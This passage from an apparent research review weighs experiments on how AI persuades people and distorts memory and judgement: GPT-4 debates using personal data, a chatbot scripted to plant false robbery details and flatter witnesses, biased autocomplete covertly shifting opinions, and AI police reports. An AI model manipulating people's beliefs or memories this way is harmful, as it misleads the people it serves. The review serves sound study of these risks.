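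AI's advantage can also depend on the argument it is making. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, readers rated GPT-4's messages about unwanted effects or social conformity as more persuasive than the human ones, but they preferred the human messages about how convenient vaccination was. These ratings are opinions of the messages, though, and people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

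*Leading and Misleading* (Hayes and Meader, 2026), a more recent conference poster, found that AI authors did better than human authors on every measure when both had the same prompt, but that the gap was smaller for changes in attitude and behaviour. This matters because two of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis come from readers' ratings of how effective a message was, so they may overstate AI's influence. The poster is also a reason not to treat it as settled that single messages from AI and people are equally persuasive.

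### GPT-4 in live debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether AI was more persuasive when it could argue back. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 900 Americans for online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The software paired each participant with GPT-4 or another participant and randomly assigned them a side. Participants had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion.

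In half the debates, the human or AI opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Salvi and colleagues compared the odds that participants moved closer to their opponent's view with the odds when the opponent was a person without this information.

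| Opponent | Change in the odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81% increase in the odds raises odds of 1 to 1 to 1.81 to 1, which is a probability of 64.4%. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as how often GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent, leaving out ties. The increase does not mean that 81% more people changed their minds. A simpler analysis put GPT-4's lead at 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

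GPT-4 had a clear advantage only when it knew something about its opponent, but this doesn't prove that personal data made the difference, because one group can have a significant result and another a non-significant one even if the two don't differ. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without them. In September 2026, they corrected a calculation error in that comparison (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The correct estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal, but this experiment can't establish that they helped at all.

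The debate format also makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. Participants had to argue for an assigned side, and in every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move further towards that side. GPT-4 therefore outperformed human opponents who, on average, did not persuade people. In the later contests with debaters and canvassers, recipients did not have to defend an assigned position, and every group of human persuaders changed minds.

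### Why did later experiments find an AI lead?

One possible reason is that newer models are better at persuasion. The seven studies tested no model newer than Claude 3.7, and the average rose from slightly below zero in the earliest studies to slightly above it by 2025. But later studies also used more conversation, so the trend does not show that better models caused the rise. Models from the same period also performed differently. In the quiz experiment, Claude 3.5 clearly beat people but DeepSeek v3 did not.

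Combining old and new results would not settle the matter, because the average would mostly describe models that few people still use. If four estimates from AI's later leads over random laypeople, selected laypeople, canvassers and debaters were added to the 12, and all had equal weight, the average would rise only to about 0.09. This assumes a standard deviation of 20 points in the newer experiments.

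The evidence that live conversation also explains the difference is weak. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people in live debates when it had no personal data. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction with an AI nor tailored AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic AI message. Conversation alone therefore does not seem to give AI a large advantage, although it may help newer models more.

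The evidence on whether stronger prompting makes AI more persuasive is mixed. In the experiment with political consultants, telling GPT-4 to write like a supporter of the reader's own party made no significant difference overall. In the later contests, researchers told AI to persuade by supplying information, and large experiments have found that such prompting increases persuasion more than personal data or a bigger model does. The large experiments varied the AI rather than the human persuaders, so they can show what makes AI more persuasive but not why it overtook people.

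Of the possible explanations, the amount that AI can write has been tested most directly against people. In the later contests, elite debaters matched AI only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The earlier studies often imposed similar limits without setting out to test them. GPT-3's messages about smoking averaged 189 words and the human messages 158, while GPT-4 was told to match the average length of the consultants' messages. In the live debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more. AI could match people under those limits and still outperform them without the limits, but the older and newer experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that length explains the whole gap.

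## The case that AI suggestion distorts memory and judgement

In the persuasion experiments, AI argued openly for a position. It can also influence people by suggestion, for example by asking a question that assumes something false, repeating an error in a summary or proposing the next few words of a sentence someone is writing. Suggestion could be harder to resist than argument, because people may not notice it and so can't evaluate it.

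The most direct evidence on memory comes from a mock police interview. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people reported more false details of a robbery after talking to a chatbot than after filling in a questionnaire. Most of the team worked at the MIT Media Lab. Elizabeth Loftus, who ran the car-crash and shopping-mall experiments, was also an author.

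### A robbery and five false details

The researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific and used a cover story to hide that the study was about memory. Each person watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop, then played Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes. After that, the researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 50.

The control group answered no questions at this stage. The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions about the film. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which moved on after each reply. The last group answered them from a generative chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and commented on their answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

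Five of the 25 questions were misleading because each took for granted something that was not in the film. One was about a security camera outside the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The other four referred to a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

After another short distraction, all four groups took a 25-question memory test, answering on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five questions were about the false details, such as whether the participant had seen the robbers arrive by car. Chan and colleagues counted each answer above 4 on these five as a false memory.

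| Group | False memories per person, out of 5 | As a percentage | Beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 10.8% | – |
| Survey | 1.08 | 21.6% | 0.54 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 26.8% | 0.80 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 36.4% | 1.28 |

The generative chatbot group had over three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The control group's errors can't have come from misleading questions, so the last column better shows what each method added. By that measure, the generative chatbot added more than twice as many false memories as the survey.

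The 36.4% figure means that the group gave 91 false answers out of a possible 250. Chan and colleagues also describe it, incorrectly, as the share of people the chatbot misled. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 30.4% from the implantation studies, which is a share of people.

### What the chatbot's replies added

The survey and the scripted chatbot mentioned each false detail once, while the generative chatbot repeated it. When one participant answered yes to the question about the security camera, the chatbot confirmed the answer and said again, falsely, that the robbers had dropped off a car there. It added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and described the participant's attention to detail as "commendable". The participant had now read about the car several times and been praised for noticing the camera.

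When another participant wrote that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that few people had noticed it. On the memory test, the participant reported having seen a tattoo.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to treat the false details as facts, to describe answers that fitted them as "in line with the evidence", and to describe answers that didn't as "not consistent with what most people said". The experiment therefore tested a chatbot set up to mislead witnesses. Chan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, but the researchers had scripted the chatbot's agreement, and it disagreed with the doubtful participant.

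Comparing the groups suggests that feedback mattered. The scripted chatbot had the chat window and the police label but gave no feedback, and its group did not have significantly more false memories than the survey group. The generative chatbot added feedback, and false memories rose. Chan and colleagues cite older research in which confirmation from an interviewer strengthened witnesses' false memories and repeated suggestions were more effective than single ones. Loftus gave a similar explanation in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* (2024): "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them."

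Feedback doesn't require generative AI. A scripted chatbot or a detective could have answered every yes with a prepared sentence about the car, but the experiment included neither. It shows that a chatbot giving false feedback distorts memory more than a form giving none, but not that a chatbot is more suggestive than a person.

### How secure the numbers are

Chan and colleagues compared the generative chatbot with the survey and the scripted chatbot, and the comparison with the survey is more secure. People who used the generative chatbot formed 0.74 more false memories on average than people who took the survey, with a margin of error of about 0.4. That difference is a Hedges' g of 0.70, far larger than the gaps between AI and people in most persuasion experiments. Users of the generative chatbot formed 0.48 more false memories on average than users of the scripted chatbot, with a margin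 of about 0.5, which amounts to 24 answers out of 250.

Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and each added comparison makes it likelier that at least one will look significant by chance. Chan and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which left both the lead over the survey (p = .012) and the lead over the scripted chatbot (p = .040) significant. However, in describing their methods they name a stricter correction, Bonferroni. With that correction, the lead over the survey would just remain significant, at about .046, but the lead over the scripted chatbot would not, at about .20. The evidence that feedback made the difference is therefore suggestive, and groups of 200 for each chatbot would have tested it much better than groups of 50.

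The number of test items matters as well as the number of people. All five false details were about one film, and some may have been easier to believe than others. For example, it is unremarkable for a robber to put cash in a backpack. A different film with five different details might have produced a larger or smaller gap between the groups, and adding participants would not show which.

People may also answer yes on the test without having a false memory. Someone who hadn't noticed a tattoo, but believed that the police had records of one, might choose 5 out of 7 without picturing anything. The experiment's measure of confidence doesn't show whether this happened. Chan and colleagues report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the generative chatbot group as in the control group. They calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from the answer, so any false memory scores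 at least 1. The control group averaged 0.48, which is possible only if people without false memories were counted as zeros. A group with more false memories would therefore score higher even if its members were no more confident in them.

It is also unclear who is most at risk. The researchers had predicted that age, gender and education would make a difference, but none did. People with less experience of chatbots had more false memories, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. Chan and colleagues suggest that general familiarity with AI may not teach people about the particular faults of chatbots. That is possible, but both findings come from an analysis of 17 factors in 200 people, so either could be due to chance.

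### False details in conversation and in photographs

The same laboratory later tested a chatbot that mixed errors into an ordinary discussion. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read and divided them into five groups. One group did nothing further with the article. Two groups read a summary of it, one honest and the other misleading, and two discussed it with a chatbot, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other.

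*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) gives more detail on the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the UK. Afterwards participants judged whether each of 15 points, ten real and five misinformation, had appeared in the original article. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest real ones. They were also less confident about the real points than people in the honest groups.

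The misleading summary is the more informative comparison, because it also contained false points. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say it increased false memories and that the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. Hedrih reports that the summary's effect was small enough to be due to chance. Both can be true, because an average can rise by an amount that isn't statistically significant. If answers varied about as much as in the robbery experiment, then with only 36 people in a group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.6 false memories out of five, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect of the summary.

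The MIT Media Lab describes this result as chatbots outdoing "traditional text-based misinformation delivery methods". However, an AI also wrote the misleading summaries, so the experiment compared two ways of receiving errors from an AI, and conversation was more harmful. People may have paid more attention when they had to reply, or they may have seen the false points more often.

A third experiment used pictures and no conversation. For *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 Americans through CloudResearch, another website for paid studies, and showed them 24 photographs over two minutes. Participants played Pac-Man, then saw versions of the same 24 pictures. For two of the four groups, the researchers had used AI tools to alter 12 of the pictures, for example by changing a woman's expression, adding a military vehicle or removing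 signs of melting ice. Two groups saw the pictures as five-second AI-generated videos.

Participants then answered a question about each original photograph, with the relevant part masked. The results below are for the 12 pictures the researchers chose for editing.

| Second set of pictures | False memories, out of 12 | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs (control) | 2.27 | – |
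| Videos made from the originals | 2.84 | 1.25 times |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 1.67 times |
| Videos made from edited photographs | 4.64 | 2.05 times |

The edits clearly increased false memories. The effect of adding movement is less certain, because the researchers did not list the difference in false memories between edited photographs and videos made from them as significant. Videos made from unedited pictures also did not differ significantly from the control.

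Participants made these errors even though the second set of images was labelled AI-enhanced and the instructions described them as filtered versions. The label didn't specify what had changed, so people couldn't use it to correct a particular memory. But the experiment didn't compare AI's edits with edits made by hand. Psychologists were planting false memories with doctored photographs long before image generators existed, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite one such study in which half the participants developed a full or partial false memory. AI clearly makes altering pictures easier, since anyone with a recent phone can now do it in a few steps.

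The MIT Media Lab says that these three experiments reveal "a consistent pattern" and an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. The pattern is real, but Pataranutaporn, Chan, Loftus and their colleague Pattie Maes co-wrote all three papers, so the matching results are weaker evidence than matching results from separate laboratories would be. All three experiments used paid online volunteers, groups of 36 to 50 people, and between five and 12 items that could produce a false memory. The later two didn't repeat the first experiment's comparison between a generative and a scripted chatbot, so they can't replicate its most distinctive result. Showing that the capacity is "unprecedented" would require a comparison with a human interviewer.

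### Errors in AI-written police reports

Police already use AI to draft reports. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes software that turns body-camera audio into a draft, which the officer completes, edits and submits. Police reports are often the only official record of an incident, and prosecutors and judges rely on them when deciding whether to detain someone or offer a plea bargain. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes other products that work from typed notes or a spoken interview with the officer, who must review the draft.

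An error in the draft could therefore do harm by surviving into the official record and by changing what the officer remembers. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on memory with 432 people in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. Participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was either accurate or contained misinformation, then took memory tests and gave their impressions. People who read the faulty report remembered the incident significantly less well and saw it differently, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

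This is useful support for the MIT experiments because it comes from a different team and a larger sample. The day's delay is also more realistic than a few minutes of Pac-Man. However, participants had only read about the incident, whereas an officer would have been there, and memories of lived events may be harder to distort. The study also compared faulty AI reports with accurate ones rather than with faulty human reports, which might have distorted memory just as much.

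Spearing and colleagues also tried two safeguards. Some participants looked for errors in the report, and some watched body-camera footage of the incident. The researchers call these safeguards "largely effective" in their journal article, but describe the protection as "partial" in their May 2026 conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* Both safeguards take more effort than a quick read-through, so requiring officers to review a draft may protect them less if they only skim it.

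### Writing a witness statement with GPT

The MIT experiments used chatbots instructed to mislead, so they can't show what happens when a witness asks an ordinary chatbot for help. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Tell Me What I Missed*. They showed 28 people a confusing 36-second film of a shop robbery. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a witness statement, using GPT-4 for help however they liked.

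Thirteen people used standard GPT-4, and the other 15 used a version that followed guidance for interviewing eyewitnesses. If a witness mentioned a vehicle, this version would ask what colour it was rather than whether it was red. Some participants submitted a statement written entirely by GPT-4, while others wrote their own and asked only for help with structure and language.

An hour later, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the film. Both groups got about 24 right. Zhou and colleagues had no group that wrote without AI, so this doesn't show that ordinary GPT-4 is harmless. Errors common to both versions would not appear as a difference between the groups. The test may also have been too hard to reveal much, since tossing a coin for every answer would give an average of 25.

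People who had used ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder in the robbery more harshly, averaging 8.2 on a scale of sympathy, against 10.0 in the guided group. This difference could easily be chance, because the p-value was .043 and the researchers tested four kinds of judgement. Among users of ordinary GPT-4, those who felt they had understood the film clearly also tended to trust GPT-4's output. In the guided group, those who felt that way tended to remember the film better. The groups had only 13 and 15 people, so these patterns would need testing in a larger experiment before anyone could rely on them.

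Zhou and colleagues cite the MIT experiments as having established that chatbots can distort eyewitness memory, but their own study did not test that claim. The evidence so far, including the police-report experiment, supports the narrower conclusion that false information from an AI enters memory much as false information from other sources does.

### Suggestions that change judgement

Suggestion can affect judgements that don't involve remembering an event. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces was more happy or more sad overall. They then saw an AI's answer, without an explanation, and could change their own. Participants changed their answer in 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. The researchers had biased the AI,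 and participants' own judgements became more biased after they worked with it.

Changing an answer after a second opinion is often sensible, and the participants knew that the AI had been trained for the task. They could not have known that the training had made it biased. Their switching is therefore weak evidence that the AI distorted their judgement, and the increase in their own bias is better evidence.

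Writing assistants offer suggestions in a less obvious form. Many email programs and word processors now propose the next few words of a sentence, which the writer can accept by pressing one key. These words may include a reason for a view, but the software presents them as help with typing rather than as persuasion.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour social media for half of them and criticise it for the rest. Independent raters judged each sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it was good, and people whose assistant criticised it were twice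 as likely to argue that it was bad.

Some of this effect came from paid volunteers accepting suggestions to finish sooner, as it was largest among the fastest writers. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the AI. In a survey afterwards, where accepting a suggestion saved no time, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. These effects are small, but with a sample of 1,506 they are unlikely to be due to chance.

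Members of the same team published two more experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants and newer models. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who were given pro-testing suggestions from GPT-3.5 ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole effect.

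In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so they could track how each person's opinion changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and GPT-4 generated the suggestions. People who received biased suggestions again moved towards the position those suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not change.

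Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, AI moved people by a similar amount, 13 points, after arguing for about a quarter of an hour. The topics, scales and control groups all differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to assume that suggestion is weaker than open argument. The suggestion experiments compared AI help with no AI help, so a human co-author with an agenda might have the same effect.

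### How the suggestions work, and whether writers notice

In the first 2026 experiment, about 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none, and their opinions shifted too. They chose to refuse, so they were not a random sample. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI accepted fewer suggestions. Those who refused therefore probably started further from the AI's view, which makes their shift more striking.

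One explanation is that reading a suggestion interrupts a writer who is still working out what to say. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people right after they wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant. Interviewer and writer watched a replay of the session together, including the suggestions. These had appeared when the writer paused, typically for about two seconds. Writers often began assessing a suggestion before they had finished their own thought, and then built on its ideas.

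Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions. When the AI had suggested a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the essay, even after they allowed for text that the writer accepted directly. Part of this link may reflect the writer's influence on the AI, because the software bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. Someone who starts a sentence about loneliness, for example, will get suggestions about loneliness. But the interviews provide evidence that the AI also influenced writers, since they record writers taking up its ideas.

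Writing may also change opinions by itself. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 experiments, told Dolan that people might adjust their views to match what they have written, infer their views from it, or have the AI's arguments fresher in their minds. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

Most participants did not think that the AI had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that in the 2026 experiments, roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". That wording combines two questions, since someone could find the suggestions reasonable while noticing that they all favoured one side. Interviews by Bhat and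 colleagues give stronger evidence. Writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, and they did not notice the AI's influence.

In the second 2026 experiment, warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions either, whether the warning came before they wrote or straight afterwards. In research on memory, by contrast, warnings after the event cut the misinformation effect by nearly half. People warned about a false memory can check whether they saw the tattoo or only read about it, but they have no such check for an opinion, and may see no reason to give up a view they have just defended in their own words. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

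## Whether AI suggestion has been compared with human suggestion

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared the effects of a modern chatbot and a person giving witnesses the same false details about the same event. For the mock police interview in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan and colleagues compared a generative chatbot with an online form, a scripted chatbot and no questioning, but not with a human interviewer.

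Chan and colleagues found that people reported an average of 1.82 false details out of five after talking to the generative chatbot. They did not test a human interviewer, so their results don't show whether the chatbot is more suggestive than a person. It could be more suggestive than a form but less suggestive than a detective. A detective with the same instructions might have produced a lower average, such as 1.4, or a higher one, such as 2.2.

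The older research on childhood memories can't replace the missing comparison with a human detective, because its rates are shares of people, while the chatbot's 36.4% is a share of answers. The average and standard deviation in the paper imply that at least 35 of the 50 people in the generative chatbot group (70%) gave one or more false answers. That figure isn't comparable with the 30.4% from the childhood studies either, because choosing 5 out of 7 when asked about a tattoo is much easier than describing a childhood event that never happened.

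Zhou and colleagues, who studied witnesses writing statements with GPT, deliberately left out a human-led group. They explain that human interviewers differ in behaviour and procedure, which would have made the AI's effects harder to isolate. This choice suited their question, but a comparison between AI and people has to include those differences.

### Robots that misled witnesses

The most direct comparison predates modern chatbots. In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (Bethel, Eakin and colleagues, 2013), 101 people watched a slideshow of a crime and then played a trivia game with a humanoid robot called NAO. Next, either the robot or a person interviewed them, with or without misleading information about the crime. After more trivia, they took a written memory test. Misleading information from the person distorted their memories, with an effect of 0.83 standard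 deviations, but the same information from the robot had no significant effect.

The person and the robot used identical scripts. Bethel says in *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* that the team told the human interviewers "to be as robotic as possible". However, each group had only about 24 people. The reported statistics imply an effect of about 0.1 for the robot, so the person's effect was larger by about 0.7, with a margin of error of about 0.8. The experiment is good evidence that the person misled witnesses, but weaker evidence that the robot misled them less.

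Buchanan (2017), in *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers*, looked for an explanation in a similar study of children, whose memories also became less accurate when a person misled them but not when a robot did. The human interviewer asked more questions than the robot, gave more affirmation and nonverbal encouragement, and mentioned more things that the children hadn't brought up. Buchanan concluded that the robot put less social pressure on the children. If Buchanan is right, the result may not apply to GPT-4, which can easily give affirmation and did so in the MIT experiment.

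*Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023) describes two experiments, with 120 people in total, in which a robot occasionally gave wrong information before a memory test for words. Participants later misremembered 77% of the wrong words as genuine, and the researchers concluded that the robot was "as powerful as humans at influencing others". When the robot warned people that it was unsure about particular words, they became more cautious overall, but the warnings did not stop those words from entering their memories.

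The two sets of results may differ because of the tasks. People may find it easier to confuse the source of a neutral word than to believe they saw an object at a crime scene. In both cases, the researchers controlled what the robot said, so neither set shows how suggestive a chatbot would be if it generated its own words.

### Careful questioning by AI and by people

Two experiments from 2025 compared chatbots with human interviewers, but the aim in both was to help witnesses remember accurately. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested 78 children aged six to eight. Each child watched a short video of a man and a child playing a game that involved taking photographs. Some of the harmless physical contact in the videos could have looked abusive in another setting.

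ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the questions for 40 of the children, and a human assistant typed in their answers and read the next question aloud. Untrained university students interviewed the other 38. ChatGPT and the students had nearly identical written instructions to ask open questions and avoid leading ones. Because every child heard a human voice, the experiment compared the questions more than it compared the interviewers.

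| Type of question | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Open ("Tell me about his hat") | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Directive ("What did they photograph?") | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Closed ("Did he wear a hat?") | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Too long | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Repeated | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Unrelated to the video | 0.5% | 9.3% |

Experts recommend open and directive questions, which made up a similar share of the average interview for ChatGPT (29%) and the students (27%). Both relied mainly on closed questions, despite the guidelines. ChatGPT asked only one open question across all its interviews.

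ChatGPT also asked fewer questions, an average of 11 compared with the students' 23. Children gave ChatGPT an average of 8.5 different correct details and the students 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave ChatGPT fewer false details, 2.05 compared with 3.45, though a table in the same paper lists 1.73 and 2.84. However, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in false details per question, so ChatGPT may have drawn out fewer errors because it asked fewer questions.

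The comparison itself also warrants caution. A student interviewed the child if a student had booked the same time slot, and ChatGPT did otherwise. Sun and colleagues call this random assignment, but children who came at times popular with students may have differed from the rest. With its sample, the study also had only a 71% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, studied the brief first account that police take soon after a crime. Ninety adults watched a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, 30 answered questions from a person, 30 answered similar questions from a scripted chatbot called ChatCharlie, and 30 gave no account. A week later, a person interviewed everyone in depth.

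The researchers counted two kinds of false detail. In an error, the witness misremembers a real item, for example by recalling a brown jacket as black. In a confabulation, the witness describes something that was not in the film.

| Average per witness | ChatCharlie | In person | No first account |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account: correct details | 37.0 | 39.5 | – |
| First account: errors | 3.9 | 4.7 | – |
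| First account: confabulations | 0.7 | 1.0 | – |
| A week later: correct details | 56.7 | 52.5 | 38.2 |
| A week later: errors | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| A week later: confabulations | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The first accounts did not differ significantly. A week later, people who had used ChatCharlie made more errors than those who had talked to a person, but they confabulated about half as often. Overall accuracy was similar, at 89% and 90%.

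The paper's text says both groups that gave a first account confabulated less than the group that gave none, which contradicts the table on confabulations. The p-values in the text match the averages only if the in-person group confabulated more than each of the other two. Dando and Adam therefore seem to have mixed up the groups in the text. If so, talking to a person first led to more invented details than talking to a chatbot, though the difference was less than one detail per witness.

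Neither experiment tested deliberate suggestion. ChatGPT had instructions to avoid leading questions, and ChatCharlie followed a list based on police guidance. The chatbots did about as well as people at careful questioning, but both ChatGPT and the students might be highly suggestive if instructed to plant a false detail.

### Biased AI and biased people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot compared the influence of AI with that of people, though on judgement rather than memory. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second, then judged whether it was more happy or more sad. Half the sets were happier and half were sadder, so an unbiased person would answer "more sad" about 50% of the time.

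The researchers began with 50 people, who answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They trained an image classifier, an AI that sorts pictures into categories, on those answers. The classifier exaggerated the slight bias and classed 65% of new sets as more sad. The researchers also showed the original answers to a second group of people, who then judged new sets and answered "more sad" 55% of the time.

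New participants then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw a partner's answer, and could switch. The partner's answers came from either the AI or the second group of people, and the researchers told some participants the true source and deceived the others. Each of the four groups had 50 people.

| Partner | Label participants saw | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in participants' own "more sad" answers |
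|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Person | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Person | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

The last column counts only answers people gave before seeing their partner's, so it measures what they had learned from earlier rounds rather than whether they were copying. The 0.9-point rise was not statistically significant.

How often people switched their answers depended mostly on whether their partner was labelled an AI or a human. The AI label raised switching by 18 percentage points on average, while answers that really came from the AI raised it by only 3. The real source mattered more for the bias that people picked up, which was 3.5 points higher with the AI's answers than with human answers, and 2.1 points higher with the AI label than with the human label.

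This is evidence that a biased AI can influence people more than other people do, but the AI answered "more sad" much more often than the human partners did. Glickman and Sharot treat that exaggeration as part of the danger, which is reasonable, because AI trained on inconsistent human answers may often magnify the biases in those answers. To find out whether the same suggestion has more effect when it comes from an AI, they would also have needed human partners who answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

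Their other main experiments had no human partners. In one, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving right and became more biased after working with a biased algorithm. In another, a hundred people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They did this before and after seeing either abstract patterns or pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a generative AI model. White men made up 85% of the managers in the generated pictures, and people who saw these pictures became more likely to choose white men. Photographs chosen by a human editor with the same bias might have had the same effect.

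### The nearest experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have tested parts of the comparison. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes an experiment in which people read a misleading article that the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI. Readers relied on the article to a similar extent in later reasoning under either label. The data were about 2.5 times as likely if the label made no difference as if it did, which is weak evidence for no difference. The experiment measured what people concluded from the article and did not test their memory of an event.

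Shao (2026), in *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory*, varied the type of misinformation in interview questions about a short story. People rated interviewers whose questions contained explicit falsehoods as less competent, sociable and moral, but these ratings were unrelated to how accurately people remembered the story. Asking people only how much they trust a chatbot would therefore be a poor substitute for testing their memories.

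*How social is social memory* (2026) examines whether a person and a computer affect memory differently, but it concerns cues that make people forget, not false details that they come to remember.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could adapt a method that already works online. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, in *The misinformation effect*, showed people a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and, in a later session, gave them statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Replacing the statements with a text interview would let researchers vary who supplies the false details. The experiment could run as follows:

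1. Each participant watches one of several films and then has an interview about it in a chat window. The interviewer introduces five false details and leaves five others alone. For half the participants the two sets are swapped, so every detail has a baseline.
2. In half the interviews, every message is scripted, including the replies to a yes, a no and an "I'm not sure". In the other half, the interviewer has the same list of false details but can write anything to get the witness to accept them.
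3. The software randomly assigns each participant to the free interviews a human or AI interviewer. It also randomly tells them that the interviewer is a person or an AI, whichever is true. This creates four groups.
4. The scripted interviews need only two groups, one for each label. If the words and the timing are identical, it makes no difference whether a person or a program presses "send".
5. A week later, participants fill in a neutral form. For each detail, they say whether they saw it in the film, learned of it in the interview, both, or are guessing.

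The scripted interviews would isolate the effect of believing that the interviewer is an AI. The free interviews would show whether an AI, using its own words, plants more false memories than a person does, and whether that depends on the label. The final form would help separate people who remember seeing a tattoo from those who only accept that there was one. It should also include a question about who they think interviewed them. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) point out that people who forget which website a statement came from may still remember that an AI wrote it.

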